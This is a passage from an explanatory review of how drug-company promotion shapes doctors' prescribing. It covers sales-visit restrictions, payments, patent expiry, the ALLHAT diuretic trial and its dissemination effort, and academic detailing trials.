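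A drug's share of its class measures doctors' choice between drugs. If a doctor switches a patient from a promoted cholesterol drug to an unpromoted one, the shares change but the number of patients treated does not. Larkin and colleagues therefore provide good evidence about which drug doctors choose, but little about how soon an eligible patient receives any drug at all.

*Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a 2021 systematic review, found that uptake of new medicines was lower and slower in organisations and areas that restricted sales visits or regulated marketing, especially among primary care doctors. Three American studies in the review linked sales visits, with or without free samples, to greater uptake. In another, doctors from medical schools that limited contact with the industry were less likely to use new medicines.

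In an editorial on the study by Larkin and his colleagues, Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley wrote that restricting doctors' contact with drug companies could lower what patients pay, but warned of risks if nobody replaced the education about new drugs that representatives provide. Their argument depends partly on how good the new drugs are. Slower uptake would have protected many patients from rofecoxib, but patients die when doctors are slow to adopt a drug that saves lives.

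### Payments to doctors

The effect of speaking fees, meals and other payments on prescribing is hard to measure because companies tend to pay doctors who already prescribe a lot or seem likely to start. Simply comparing paid and unpaid doctors therefore exaggerates the effect.

In *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, Carey, Lieber and Miller (2021) compared each doctor's prescribing of a drug before and after a payment linked to that drug. They matched federal payment records from 2013 to 2015 with prescriptions paid for by Medicare. Doctors prescribed more of the drug in the months just after a payment, and larger payments appeared to have larger effects. The drugs doctors moved towards were slightly less effective on average, but the difference was probably too small to matter to patients.

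The same researchers examined five major drugs that lost patent protection. Doctors who had received payments from the brand's maker moved their patients to generics as quickly as other doctors did. Payments thus seem to have limited influence when a generic is available, perhaps because pharmacists and insurers then make much of the choice.

Older research on contact with companies is less consistent. *Association between physicians’ interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a 2017 systematic review, covered eight studies of sales visits. Five linked the visits to more prescribing of promoted drugs, higher spending, lower prescribing quality or earlier awareness of the drugs. The other three found such links for some drugs or kinds of contact but not for others. Two of the eight had a high risk of bias. In one study of primary care doctors, those who used information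 from representatives prescribed more drugs outside the recommended list.

*Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* cites a high-quality study suggesting that limits on gifts reduced the uptake of new medicines more than rules that only required companies to disclose gifts. If so, gifts have some influence on uptake, and disclosure does not fully remove it.

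### When the patent expires

A patent's expiry date depends mainly on when the company applied for it, not on how well the drug is selling that year. Promotion and price both fall when the patent expires, with opposite effects on use. More people should take the drug if doctors and patients respond mainly to price, but use may fall if promotion matters more.

Castanheira, Ornaghi and Siotis (2019), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Generic Entry*, tested this with American sales data for 1994 to 2003. They followed 95 drugs that lost exclusivity during those years and counted the brand together with its generic copies, so a switch between them did not count as lost sales. Their measure of promotion included sales visits, free samples and journal advertisements.

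| Change from before to after expiry | Sold through pharmacies | Used in hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the drug, brand and generics together | −44% | −45% |
| Promotion | −89% | −85% |
| The drug's share of its market, by volume | −31% | −26% |

Promotion had already fallen by half when the generics arrived. Three years later, the typical drug had no promotion. The number of doses sold also fell by more than 25 per cent on average, so the drugs did not lose market share only because rivals grew faster. Drugs that still had a patent gained an average of 15 per cent in market share after a competitor lost its patent.

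The losses were larger in markets with more promotion. When the researchers gave more weight to drugs whose competitors advertised heavily, the fall in market share grew to 40 per cent in pharmacies and 35 per cent in hospitals. Competitors gained less in hospitals, which keep the savings when they buy a cheaper drug and so pay more attention to price. They also gained less in markets where the drugs worked in several ways and so were poorer substitutes for one another. Both patterns fit an explanation based on price and promotion.

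A company may also move patients to its own newer drug before the old drug's patent expires (evergreening), as Merck could with Mevacor and Zocor. Castanheira and colleagues found 20 cases in which the company losing exclusivity had another patented drug in the same market. Competing drugs gained more in those markets, but they also gained in the other markets, so evergreening explains only part of the shift. Evergreening also relies on promotion to persuade doctors to switch.

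The size of promotion's effect on sales is much less certain. The simplest estimate by Castanheira and colleagues implies that 1 per cent more promotion raises a drug's market share by about 0.1 per cent. After they corrected for errors in the data and for the influence of sales on promotion, the figure rose to about 2 per cent, which they note is high compared with earlier work.

A rough calculation from the pharmacy figures narrows the range. Suppose that the volume sold depends on price and promotion in this way:

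Q₁ / Q₀ = (P₁ / P₀)^(−η) × (A₁ / A₀)^ε

After expiry, the drug's price was 0.56 times its earlier level, its promotion 0.11 times and its volume, measured by market share, 0.69 times. If price had no influence on doctors' choices, the responsiveness of volume to promotion (ε) would have to be about 0.17 to produce that fall in volume. One of the pharmacy estimates by Castanheira and colleagues puts the responsiveness of volume to price (η) at about 1.5. The lower price alone would then have raised volume to 2.3 times its earlier level, and ε would have to be about 0.55 for volume to fall by 31 per cent instead.

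Losing the promotion therefore reduced these drugs' sales by between 31 and 71 per cent, before any gain from the lower price. The calculation leaves out what competitors did. It also attributes the whole decline to price and promotion, though some drugs were probably losing sales to better ones. Castanheira and colleagues' own estimates control for the number of competitors, the time left on each patent and lasting differences in quality between drugs.

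Other researchers have found smaller declines or none. Lakdawalla, Philipson and Wang (2006) estimated in *Intellectual Property and Marketing* that patent expiry reduced sales volume for the first year and raised it in the long run. They estimated that the early decline cost consumers at least $400,000 a month for each drug. Over the long run, consumers gained about 15 per cent less from expiry than they would have if only the price had changed. Lakdawalla and Philipson (2012) found in *Does Intellectual Property Restrict Output?* that the volume sold often did not rise after expiry.

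Castanheira and colleagues describe monthly figures in which 60 per cent of drugs gained volume in the first two months around generic entry but lost the gain by the fourth month. Pharmacies stocking up on the new generics may explain the brief increase. Lichtenberg and Duflos (2009) examined nearly all prescription drugs sold in the United States, and in a later article they estimated that patent expiry had no net effect on use. Castanheira and colleagues also cite work by Aitken that found increased sales.

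These findings disagree about how much use declines. But if use stays level after prices fall by nearly half, the loss of promotion is a likely reason, because price cuts that large should attract more users if they have any effect. The data from Castanheira and colleagues end in 2003, though, and insurers have since pushed patients towards generics more strongly. Generics now make up about 85 per cent of prescriptions by volume (Siotis, 2023), so a drug that loses its promoter today may keep more of its patients.

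### Brand choice and speed

The patent figures suggest that 10 per cent more promotion raises a drug's sales by roughly 2 to 5 per cent. The results from the academic medical centres are compatible with this. At that rate, the promoted drugs' share would fall by 9 per cent if the rules removed between 15 and 40 per cent of the promotion that reached doctors. A reduction of that size is plausible for rules that limited visits but left advertising alone.

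Promotional spending that was 17 per cent higher in Canada should have raised ramipril prescribing there by 3 to 9 per cent compared with the United States. Instead, after a year of growth at the rates measured in each country, Canadian prescribing was more than twice as high as American prescribing, relative to where each started. Promotion may work better just after a major trial, when representatives have something new to say. But it would have to work many times better to account for the gap, and Canadian doctors' participation in the trial is a simpler explanation for most of it.

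Most of these estimates describe how promotion moves patients from one drug to another. When a drug's patent expires and its promotion stops, competitors gain share from it. When rules limit sales visits, unpromoted drugs gain share from promoted ones. Promotion of t-PA likewise did more to win patients from streptokinase than to increase the number treated.

There is less evidence on how promotion affects the speed of treatment itself. The studies of new medicines suggest that sales visits lead to earlier first prescriptions, but a new medicine often replaces an older one, so earlier use does not always mean that more people are treated. Spironolactone was not promoted, yet its use among patients with heart failure grew about as fast as the use of promoted ramipril in the United States. To measure how much promotion speeds up treatment, researchers would need to follow eligible but untreated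 patients in places with and without sales visits. Juurlink and his colleagues followed a similar group in Ontario, but there was no promotion anywhere, so they had no promoted group for comparison.

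## Diuretics for high blood pressure after the ALLHAT trial

Doctors added spironolactone to a heart failure patient's other drugs, so no company lost a sale when they prescribed it. A cheap drug for high blood pressure is harder to establish because it competes with branded drugs as the first treatment. In December 2002, a large American trial called ALLHAT found that a thiazide-type diuretic, which cost pennies a day, was at least as good a first treatment as newer, more expensive drugs. Thiazide prescribing rose for some months and then levelled off. The government then paid researchers from the trial to explain the result to other doctors.

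### The trial

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the public body that had sponsored the propranolol trial, began ALLHAT in 1994. The trial cost $102 million, according to *A quasi-experimental test of an intervention*, a paper on a later attempt to raise thiazide use. Pfizer, which sold two of the drugs tested, also helped fund it.

Use of diuretics fell relative to newer blood pressure drugs during the 1980s and early 1990s, according to NHLBI's *Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT)*. By 1996 diuretics had also disappeared from the journal advertisements that Wang and colleagues sampled. The newer drugs all lowered blood pressure, but it was unclear whether they prevented more heart attacks, strokes and deaths than diuretics did. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site, points out that drug companies have little incentive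 to test their products against each other. The seller of an expensive drug stands to lose a great deal if a cheap one works equally well.

ALLHAT enrolled more than 42,000 people aged 55 or older at 623 centres, mostly in the United States. Besides high blood pressure, all of them had something else that made heart disease more likely, for example diabetes or a smoking habit. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four drugs, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

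- Chlorthalidone, a thiazide-type diuretic, was the standard treatment for comparison.
- Amlodipine, a calcium channel blocker, was Pfizer's Norvasc.
- Lisinopril was an ACE inhibitor.
- Doxazosin, Pfizer's Cardura, was an alpha-blocker, a drug that relaxes the blood vessels by blocking some of the effects of adrenaline.

If the first drug did not control a patient's blood pressure, the doctor could add others, such as a beta-blocker. The researchers followed patients for an average of 4.9 years. They stopped the doxazosin group early, in 2000, and 33,357 patients remained in the other three groups.

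The main outcome, a heart attack or death from coronary heart disease, occurred in 11.5 per cent of patients on chlorthalidone, 11.3 per cent on amlodipine and 11.4 per cent on lisinopril, so the three drugs were effectively equal on this measure. *Effects of Posttrial Antihypertensive Drugs on Morbidity and Mortality*, a later follow-up of the participants, reports that chlorthalidone was superior to all three other trial drugs on heart failure, a secondary outcome. Amlodipine raised the risk of heart failure by 38 per cent compared with chlorthalidone.

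NHLBI recommended diuretics as the first choice for most patients. It added that most people with high blood pressure need more than one drug, one of which should generally be a diuretic. The case for diuretics was that they protected equally well against heart attacks, protected better against heart failure and were much cheaper, by a factor of 10 to 20 compared with the newer brands, according to Curt Furberg, who chaired the trial's steering committee. JNC 7, a national guideline, adopted the recommendation in 2003.

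### A short rise in prescribing

Stafford, Monti and colleagues (2006), in *Long-term and short-term changes in antihypertensive prescribing by office-based physicians*, used a continuing national survey of American doctors to follow prescribing from 1990 to 2004. They found that thiazide prescribing rose immediately after the ALLHAT results, but the increase was short-lived. Prescribing of ACE inhibitors fell, and prescribing of calcium channel blockers hardly changed. Prescribing moved within months in the direction the evidence supported, so the news had clearly reached many doctors.

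Diuretic use had also been recovering before the trial's results came out. ACE inhibitors and calcium channel blockers had both overtaken diuretics in 1993, but diuretics moved back ahead of calcium channel blockers in 2000. Some of the rise in early 2003 may therefore have continued an existing trend.

Prescribing grew most for angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs), a class that ALLHAT had not tested. ARBs act on the same hormone system as ACE inhibitors, at a later step, and companies still had exclusive rights to them in these years. *Changes in Antihypertensive Prescribing During US Outpatient Visits for Uncomplicated Hypertension* reports that prescription of ARBs rose from 1 per cent in 1995 to 23 per cent in 2004. Stafford, Monti and colleagues found that this growth continued after December 2002. ALLHAT showed that three newer drugs were no better than a diuretic, which gave doctors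 no reason to expect more from a fourth but didn't rule out an advantage. ARBs also cause less coughing than ACE inhibitors, which benefits some patients.

*Impact of the ALLHAT/JNC7 Dissemination Project on Thiazide-Type Diuretic Use* (Stafford, Bartholomew and colleagues, 2010) found that growth in thiazide use did not resume nationally between 2004 and 2008.

Prescriptions for patients starting treatment reflect doctors' current opinions better than total use does, because patients whose blood pressure is already under control have little reason to change drugs. According to *Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010*, earlier studies had found that ALLHAT and the new guideline raised the number of patients starting on a thiazide by 5 to 10 per cent. But among Medicare patients starting treatment, the share who received a thiazide,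 the class the guideline recommended for most people, fell from 19.2 per cent in 2007 to 17.9 per cent in 2010, eight years after the trial. In 2010, 31.3 per cent received an ACE inhibitor and 26.9 per cent a beta-blocker.

### The fall of doxazosin

The doxazosin result came out almost three years before the rest. Patients on doxazosin had 25 per cent more cardiovascular events than those on chlorthalidone and were twice as likely to be hospitalised for heart failure, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Clinical Alert*. The two groups had similar rates of heart attack and of death from any cause. The trial's project officer said that the researchers could not conclude that doxazosin was harmful, only that it had not worked as well as the diuretic. NHLBI advised patients on any alpha-blocker to talk to their doctors about alternatives.

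Use of alpha-blockers had grown steadily from 1996 to 1999. It then fell on every available measure.

| Alpha-blockers, United States | 1999 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prescriptions | 5.15 million | 3.79 million | −26% |
| All prescriptions dispensed | 17.2 million | 13.4 million | −22% |
| Use reported by office doctors | 2.26 million | 1.03 million | −54% |

Doctors also prescribe alpha-blockers for an enlarged prostate, which ALLHAT did not study. That use probably kept the pharmacy totals from falling further.

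Pfizer had tried to limit the damage to Cardura, which had sales of about $800 million a year. Public Citizen, a consumer group critical of the drug industry, accused the company of "stonewalling" to protect the drug. According to internal documents that critics filed with a petition in January 2001, Pfizer hired a research agency to find out how much doctors knew about the result, and the agency found that few in any specialty knew of it. Cardura's worldwide sales hardly changed for the rest of 2000. Doctors can therefore also be slow to learn of bad news about a drug, at least while its seller has reason to keep it quiet.

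Researchers who looked for other causes of the fall in alpha-blocker use found that changes in price, the switch to generics and competition from other drugs had contributed little, but thought that the end of alpha-blocker marketing might have hastened it. Cardura lost its exclusivity in 2000, the year the result came out, so Pfizer had less and less reason to defend it. In the data from Castanheira and colleagues, the average drug lost 31 per cent of its market share in pharmacies after its patent expired. A 22 per cent decline in dispensed alpha-blockers would therefore not be unusual for drugs that were simply no longer promoted. The steeper fall in the use reported by office doctors is better evidence that the trial itself changed their minds.

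Doctors responded more strongly to the news about doxazosin than to the news about thiazides, but these are only two cases. A doctor who gave up doxazosin could replace it with any of several branded drugs. The companies selling those drugs gained when doctors abandoned doxazosin, but all of them stood to lose sales if doctors switched to diuretics. Their sales representatives may therefore have helped to spread the doxazosin result, though there is no direct evidence that they did.

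The case of amlodipine suggests that unfavorable trial results are not enough by themselves to change prescribing. ALLHAT found more heart failure with amlodipine as well as with doxazosin, yet prescribing of calcium channel blockers remained stable after December 2002. Pfizer had exclusive rights to amlodipine until 2007, which gave it a strong reason to keep promoting the drug. The evidence against amlodipine was also weaker, since it had matched the diuretic on the main outcome and its part of the trial had not been stopped early. Either difference from doxazosin could explain why doctors kept prescribing amlodipine.

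### Investigators as educators

Landers (2004), in *Forces marshalled to spread word of hypertension study*, reported that the government was borrowing the drug companies' method by having doctors who had worked on ALLHAT explain the results to colleagues in primary care, at a cost of about $4 million. The plan also included brochures, public service announcements, and approaches to the committees that decide which drugs insurers and public health systems cover. Furberg said that researchers usually publish a trial, assume that doctors will read it and change their practice, and move on, an approach he said "doesn't work."

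Some specialists objected to the plan. Edward Frohlich of the Ochsner Medical Foundation welcomed the effort but questioned whether research money should pay for it. Michael Weber, editor of the *American Journal of Hypertension*, thought it would draw NHLBI into a political and economic dispute and weaken its scientific standing.

Between 2004 and 2007, 147 trained investigator-educators spoke to 18,524 physicians at 1,698 venues, an average of about 11 physicians per venue and 126 per educator. *Getting clinical trial results into practice* (Bartholomew, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) describes the project's design and implementation.

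The project's budget was small compared with both the cost of the trial and commercial spending on rival drugs. It was about 4 per cent of what ALLHAT had cost, or roughly $216 for each physician reached. The United States then had about 700,000 doctors treating patients, so the educators reached fewer than 3 per cent of them, though a larger share of those in primary care. Spread over all 700,000, the budget was less than $6 per doctor for the entire project. The closest commercial comparison is with ramipril, an ACE inhibitor. By Majumdar and colleagues' figures, spending on visits to promote it was $23 per American physician in the year after its trial reported. The comparison is rough because the years and the ways of counting doctors differ. But ramipril was one of many branded blood pressure drugs, and their sellers together must have spent many times what the project did.

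### What the county figures can show

The 2010 evaluation by Stafford, Bartholomew and colleagues compared thiazide prescribing in counties with different levels of project activity. In pharmacy records, prescribing rose by 8.7 per cent in counties with project activities and by 3.9 per cent in those without. A survey of physicians measured the share of visits for high blood pressure at which the doctor recorded a thiazide.

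| Project activity in the county | Change in share of visits with a thiazide, 2004 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| Highest | +8.6 points (37.9% to 46.5%) |
| Moderate | +2 points |
| Low | −2 points |
| None | +2 points |

The evaluation found a statistically significant trend across the four groups, but almost all of the apparent effect comes from the most active group. Counties with moderate activity did no better than those with none, and counties with a little did worse. If the talks worked, the rise should have been steadily larger in counties with more of them.

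The project did not assign counties at random. The educators were ALLHAT investigators, who presumably found it easiest to arrange talks near their workplaces. Doctors there may have taken part in the trial or known colleagues who had, and some would probably have prescribed more thiazides without hearing a talk. Groups that invited a speaker may also have been more open to the message. Comparing changes over time can't correct for this if doctors in the active counties were already changing their prescribing faster.

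County averages also combine doctors who heard a talk with those who did not. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five doctors in the active counties attended, and that all doctors there prescribed equally often. If only the attendees responded, their thiazide prescribing would have had to grow by 24 percentage points more than elsewhere to produce the 4.8-point gap in the pharmacy records. That is a large change to expect from one group talk. The gap is more believable if attendees passed the message on to colleagues, but the county figures cannot show whether they did.

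Stafford, Bartholomew and colleagues called the effect small and consistent with the small dose of education doctors had received, and suggested that outside influences could have reduced it. I.M. Matters' *Education effort increased thiazide use* (2010), a report from an American physicians' newsletter, notes that the project had to compete with public criticism of ALLHAT from the drug industry and others. The talks probably did some good where the most were given, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence from the beta-blocker trial, which randomly assigned Minnesota hospitals to opinion leaders.

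The evaluation described the project as academic detailing. In a commentary published alongside the evaluation, Jerry Avorn, who invented that method, praised the effort but objected that academic detailing typically means a one-to-one visit, whereas the ALLHAT educators spoke to groups. He thought this was probably a major reason for the small effect. His explanation is plausible, because a speaker addressing 11 doctors can't easily find out why each of them avoids diuretics. But the project didn't test it, since no comparison group received individual visits. As the method's inventor, Avorn also had an interest in keeping a weak result from counting against it.

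### Other reasons for the weak response

Scientists disagreed about ALLHAT, which gave doctors a respectable reason not to change their prescribing. Weber told Landers that the trial showed little more than that the drugs seemed similar, and that its design had favoured the diuretic. His complaint about the design has some merit. When an ACE inhibitor alone is not enough, doctors usually add a diuretic, but routinely allowing this in ALLHAT would have made the drugs harder to compare. Patients on lisinopril often received a beta-blocker instead, which works less well with an ACE inhibitor, and their blood pressure stayed slightly higher than that of patients on chlorthalidone. This difference may explain part of the diuretic's advantage over lisinopril.

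The objection is a much weaker reason to start patients on a more expensive drug. Even if the design hid a small benefit of lisinopril, no trial had shown one of any size in patients like these. Weber also argued that diuretics might not be cheaper in the long run, because patients on full doses need frequent blood tests and visits. Diuretics can lower blood potassium and raise blood sugar, so patients do need some testing. But patients on ACE inhibitors need potassium and kidney tests too, which reduces the difference in cost.

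Falling prices for competing drugs weakened the case for diuretics. A doctor's blog post, KevinMD's *130 million study that no one listened* (2008), gives this as the main reason why ALLHAT had so little impact. By 2008, lisinopril and amlodipine were on many insurers' lists of cheap generic drugs. The timing fits lisinopril well. Generic versions reached American pharmacies in 2002, a few months before the trial reported, so a doctor who preferred ACE inhibitors could choose one that was nearly as cheap as a diuretic. But generic amlodipine arrived only in 2007, and thiazide growth had stopped by 2004. Falling prices also don't explain the rise of ARBs, which were still expensive.

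Generic lisinopril also complicates the explanation based on promotion. Its makers had as little reason to pay for sales visits as the makers of diuretics, yet ACE inhibitors remained more popular. Years of earlier promotion may have made prescribing them a habit, and companies were still promoting other ACE inhibitors. *National guidelines and clinical evidence only modestly influence prescribing of antihypertensive agents*, a government summary of the work by Stafford, Monti and colleagues, suggests that promotion, competition, insurance coverage and purchasing contracts may have offset the effect of guidelines and trials. The survey of prescribing did not measure how much each of these factors mattered.

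Many doctors also had a low opinion of diuretics. The KevinMD post describes thiazides as relatively weak when used alone. But in ALLHAT, chlorthalidone controlled blood pressure at least as well as the drugs it was compared with. American doctors mostly prescribed a different thiazide, hydrochlorothiazide, often at low doses that lower blood pressure less. Their experience with it, even if accurate, could have led them to underestimate chlorthalidone.

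More information alone seems unlikely to have overcome these doubts. *Printed educational messages fail to increase use of thiazides as first-line medication* (Zwarenstein, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial in Canadian primary care in which the messages made no difference.

A rule had a much larger effect in Norway, where the authorities required doctors to prescribe a thiazide first for new patients with uncomplicated high blood pressure. *The Effects of Mandatory Prescribing of Thiazides for Newly Treated, Uncomplicated Hypertension* followed 61 practices before and after the rule took effect. The thiazide share of prescriptions for these patients had been steady at around 10 per cent. It began to rise in the three months before the rule took effect, then settled at around 25 per cent, so about three-quarters of these prescriptions were still for other drugs. The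 study had no comparison group without the rule, but such a sudden change after a flat trend is hard to attribute to anything else.

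## Academic detailing

Academic detailing tries to persuade doctors through visits by independent educators, who present evidence using sales representatives' techniques. Unlike Norway's thiazide rule, it does not need a government willing to tell doctors what to prescribe.

### What doctors believed about two drugs

In 1982 Avorn, Chen and Hartley published a survey of primary care doctors about two kinds of drug whose advertising contradicted the research. Propoxyphene, sold as Darvon, was a prescription painkiller less effective than aspirin. Cerebral vasodilators, which widen blood vessels in the brain, were sold for senility but did not help it. The doctors said advertisements and sales representatives had little influence on them. But their beliefs about both drugs matched the commercial messages rather than the research, according to Soumerai and Avorn (1984) in *Efficacy and Cost-Containment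 in Hospital Pharmacotherapy*.

The match does not prove that advertising caused the beliefs, because some patients feel better after taking any pill, and a doctor who sees this often may conclude that the drug works. But the survey shows that doctors can sincerely credit science for a belief that the science contradicts, so their own accounts are weak evidence of what influences them.

Avorn had proposed a remedy before the survey appeared. In 1979 a federal research agency asked for ideas on improving the quality and economy of prescribing. He suggested combining independent reviews of the evidence with the drug industry's method of one-to-one visits, according to Alosa Health, a non-profit that runs such visits and is associated with Avorn.

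### The trial in four states

*Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach* (Avorn and Soumerai, 1983) reported the first large test of academic detailing. The researchers used Medicaid records to find 435 office doctors in Arkansas, New Hampshire, Vermont and Washington, D.C., who prescribed moderate or large amounts of at least one of three targets. The targets were propoxyphene; vasodilators given for senility or for claudication, a leg pain caused by poor circulation; and cephalexin, an antibiotic that worked but cost more than equally suitable ones.

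The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to three groups. The control group received nothing. Doctors in the print group received a drug bulletin by post, and some also received six illustrated "unadvertisements" arguing against the target drugs. Doctors in the visit group received the printed materials and were offered two visits, averaging 18 minutes, from one of seven clinical pharmacists.

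Ninety-two per cent of the doctors who were offered a visit accepted. The visit group reduced its prescribing of the target drugs by 14 per cent compared with the control group (p = 0.0001). The print group showed no significant change. Soumerai, McLaughlin and Avorn (1989) add in *Improving Drug Prescribing in Primary Care* that the reduction lasted at least nine months from the start of the programme. They looked for a switch to other drugs and found only a possible rise in aspirin, which the pharmacists had recommended.

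Because the print group received the same kind of materials, the trial is good evidence that the conversation itself reduced the targeted prescribing. But about six-sevenths of that prescribing continued. The pharmacists were also asking doctors to stop using poor or overpriced drugs, which is a different task from getting them to start a neglected treatment, such as a beta-blocker after a heart attack.

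### How a visit works

Soumerai and Avorn (1990) explain the method step by step in *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making*. They had interviewed and videotaped former sales representatives to learn how the industry did it.

A company always aims to sell more of its product, but a non-commercial programme must first decide which prescribing matters most and what doctors should do instead. In Tennessee, for instance, researchers found from Medicaid records that general practitioners were giving children tetracycline, which can permanently discolour growing teeth. The researchers' programme aimed to replace it with safer antibiotics.

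The next task is to learn why doctors prescribe as they do. Companies use group interviews and surveys to find out, and academic programmes adopted these methods. A doctor may know the pharmacology and still prescribe a useless drug because patients ask for it, or because nursing home staff want a confused resident kept quiet. More data on the drug will not change that doctor's mind. The Harvard team therefore also wrote advice on handling patients' requests.

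Sales representatives and academic educators both keep asking the doctor questions during the visit. A publication for sales staff recommended questions as a way to get the doctor into the habit of agreeing before the representative asked for a commitment. Academic educators ask them to find an obstacle they can remove. Some doctors, for example, did not know how poorly propoxyphene compared with other painkillers. A more recent review of such programmes, *A realist synthesis of educational outreach visiting and integrated academic detailing* (Luetsch, Wong and Rowett, 2023), also emphasises relationships and dialogue.

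Sales representatives spend most of their time on opinion leaders and doctors who could prescribe a lot of the product. Academic programmes focus on the same doctors, but their reason for visiting heavy prescribers is that each visit affects more prescriptions. In the four-state trial, heavy prescribers reduced their use of the targeted drugs by the same percentage as lighter prescribers. The Minnesota trial of opinion leaders later showed that respected local doctors can also change their colleagues' use of beta-blockers without outside visitors.

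Doctors trust academic visitors more easily than company representatives, who they know want a sale. Companies try to offset this by citing trials at prestigious hospitals and sponsoring scientific meetings. The pharmacists in the four-state trial came from a medical school programme, which probably helps to explain why so few doctors turned them away.

Sales representatives and academic educators both present two sides of an argument, because a knowledgeable listener distrusts someone who ignores the obvious objection. A sales representative briefly concedes a rival drug's strengths and then plays them down. When the Harvard team asked doctors at a teaching hospital to use the antibiotic gentamicin instead of tobramycin, many of the doctors believed a marketing claim that tobramycin did less damage to the kidneys. The educators raised the issue themselves and supplied studies that had found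 no meaningful difference. Unlike a sales representative, an academic educator is supposed to change the recommendation if the evidence contradicts it.

The message has to be short. A representative typically had five to eight minutes with a doctor and promoted two or three products at most, repeating a few points about each. Academic educators also repeat a few points and leave simple illustrated material. One unadvertisement for nursing homes had a photograph of a resident being comforted at bedtime, as an alternative to a sedative, with practical advice and references on the back. The team also considered handing out an empty sample pack labelled as the best antibiotic for viral infections, but never did.

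Doctors give up a habit more easily if they have something to do instead. The pharmacists recommended aspirin in place of propoxyphene. For claudication they suggested short walks, and supplied a leaflet on which the doctor could write an exercise programme like a prescription. The alternative also has to be available. If Medicaid pays for a prescription painkiller but not for over-the-counter aspirin, the worse drug costs the patient less. Sales representatives deal with the same problem by making sure local pharmacies stock their product.

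Finally, the educator returns to ask how the change went, praise progress and discuss difficult cases. In the four-state trial, doctors who had a second visit changed their prescribing roughly twice as much as those who had only one. However, the researchers did not assign second visits at random, and doctors willing to see the pharmacist again may have been more receptive from the start.

Drug company representatives also make return visits, often with free samples, and invite the doctor to try the drug on a few patients. Such an informal trial cannot separate the drug's effect from a placebo effect. Some companies also rewarded prescribing directly. Doctors who prescribed Ayerst's brand of propranolol, a beta-blocker, and filled in a short form could earn bonuses to exchange for free flights. Academic detailing leaves out gifts, samples and sales commissions.

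The Harvard pharmacists, who already knew the pharmacology, needed only a manual and about two days of training, while European sales representatives trained for an average of 14 weeks. The pharmacists watched videotapes of a former representative trying to persuade Avorn, who played a hostile doctor, then an indifferent one, then a receptive one.

### Repeating the result

A Tennessee trial published in the same year suggested that the choice of visitor matters. It aimed to reduce office doctors' use of the expensive cephalosporins and of three antibiotics that they should rarely or never have used in the patients concerned. Soumerai and colleagues report that one visit of less than 15 minutes from an experienced physician reduced the number of patients receiving the three unsuitable antibiotics by 44 per cent. A visit from a recently qualified pharmacist had no significant effect on that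 number. There was only one such pharmacist, so the trial can't show whether her profession, her inexperience or something else made the difference.

The physicians' visits also lost some of their effect. Inappropriate prescribing was 55 per cent lower in the first year but only 29 per cent lower in the second. When a senior physician from the same project visited heavy prescribers of the tranquilliser diazepam (Valium), their overall prescribing fell no faster than that of doctors he had not visited.

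*A randomised controlled trial of the effect of educational outreach* (Freemantle, Nazareth and colleagues, 2002) reports a larger test in ordinary conditions in England. The researchers trained community pharmacists for three days and sent them to general practices in 12 health authorities. Each practice received visits about two of four guidelines, and its treatment of patients under the other two served as the comparison. The researchers examined the records of 11,328 patients in 69 practices.

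| Guideline | Change in share of patients treated as recommended (unadjusted) |
|---|---|
| Low-dose aspirin for patients with angina | +7 points |
| Older antidepressants before newer ones | +4 points |
| ACE inhibitors for heart failure | +2 points |
| Ibuprofen before other NSAIDs | −3 points |

Overall, the visits raised the share of patients treated as recommended by 5.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 8.7), from 41 per cent at the start. This was less than the 8-point gain the researchers had planned the trial to detect, which they considered the smallest worth the cost of the visits. The best result was for aspirin, a cheap drug that no company was promoting through such visits, so the method can increase the use of such a drug as well as reduce the use of others.

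Practices with one or two doctors improved by 13.5 points, but larger ones improved by only 1.4, which could be chance. The pharmacists met each practice as a group, and only 48 per cent of doctors in the larger practices attended, compared with 96 per cent in the small ones. Attendance does not seem to explain the difference, because practices where most doctors came did no better than the rest. Freemantle and colleagues suggest that doctors in a large practice share habits that are harder for a visitor to change.

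Matthew Lockyer, a general practitioner, had reviewed the paper and advised against publishing it. In comments printed alongside it, he objected that the effect was small, its confidence interval was wide, and one of the four guidelines, on NSAIDs, had moved practice in the wrong direction. The researchers thought the NSAID result was probably chance, because a count of more than 20,000 prescriptions showed a 3 per cent shift towards ibuprofen. That defence is reasonable, but they did the count after seeing the result. The overall effect is more reliable than the figures for single drugs.

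### A review of 118 studies

*Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 118 studies published between 2007 and 2022, including 38 randomised trials. Its main results come from the 36 studies with the lowest risk of bias. At least one measure of prescribing improved significantly in 25 of these. The median change was 4.0 percentage points in the intended direction, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.3 to 11.3 points. An earlier review of 69 randomised trials found a typical effect of about 5 points.

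Where the educators met doctors individually, 69 per cent of the prescribing measures improved significantly, compared with 42 per cent for group or mixed meetings. This gives some support to Avorn's view that the talks after ALLHAT had little effect because they were given to groups. Programmes that supplemented the visits, for example with computer reminders or figures on the doctor's own prescribing, improved 68 per cent of their measures, compared with 34 per cent for visits alone.

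Programmes that used visits alone had a median change of only 1.6 points, but the typical change did not differ significantly between programmes with and without additions to the visits, or between individual and other meetings. Most studies were not designed to compare these features, so the more elaborate programmes may have succeeded for other reasons. This makes it harder to say what the visits achieved by themselves.

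Avorn is one of the review's authors, and some of the others work at Alosa Health. The work was supported by the detailing service of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs American hospitals and clinics for former soldiers (Avorn, 2024). These are interested parties, though their review did report that nearly a third of the better studies found no improvement.

The trials aimed at heavily promoted drugs had mixed results. In two Norwegian cities, a single 20-minute visit to each general practitioner reduced prescribing of the painkiller diclofenac. In Portugal, similar visits did not reduce prescribing of COX-2 inhibitors such as Celebrex. A trial in 14 American practices combined a group session with computer alerts and reduced the share of prescriptions for heavily marketed sleeping pills. The alerts alone worked about as well, so the session seems to have added little.

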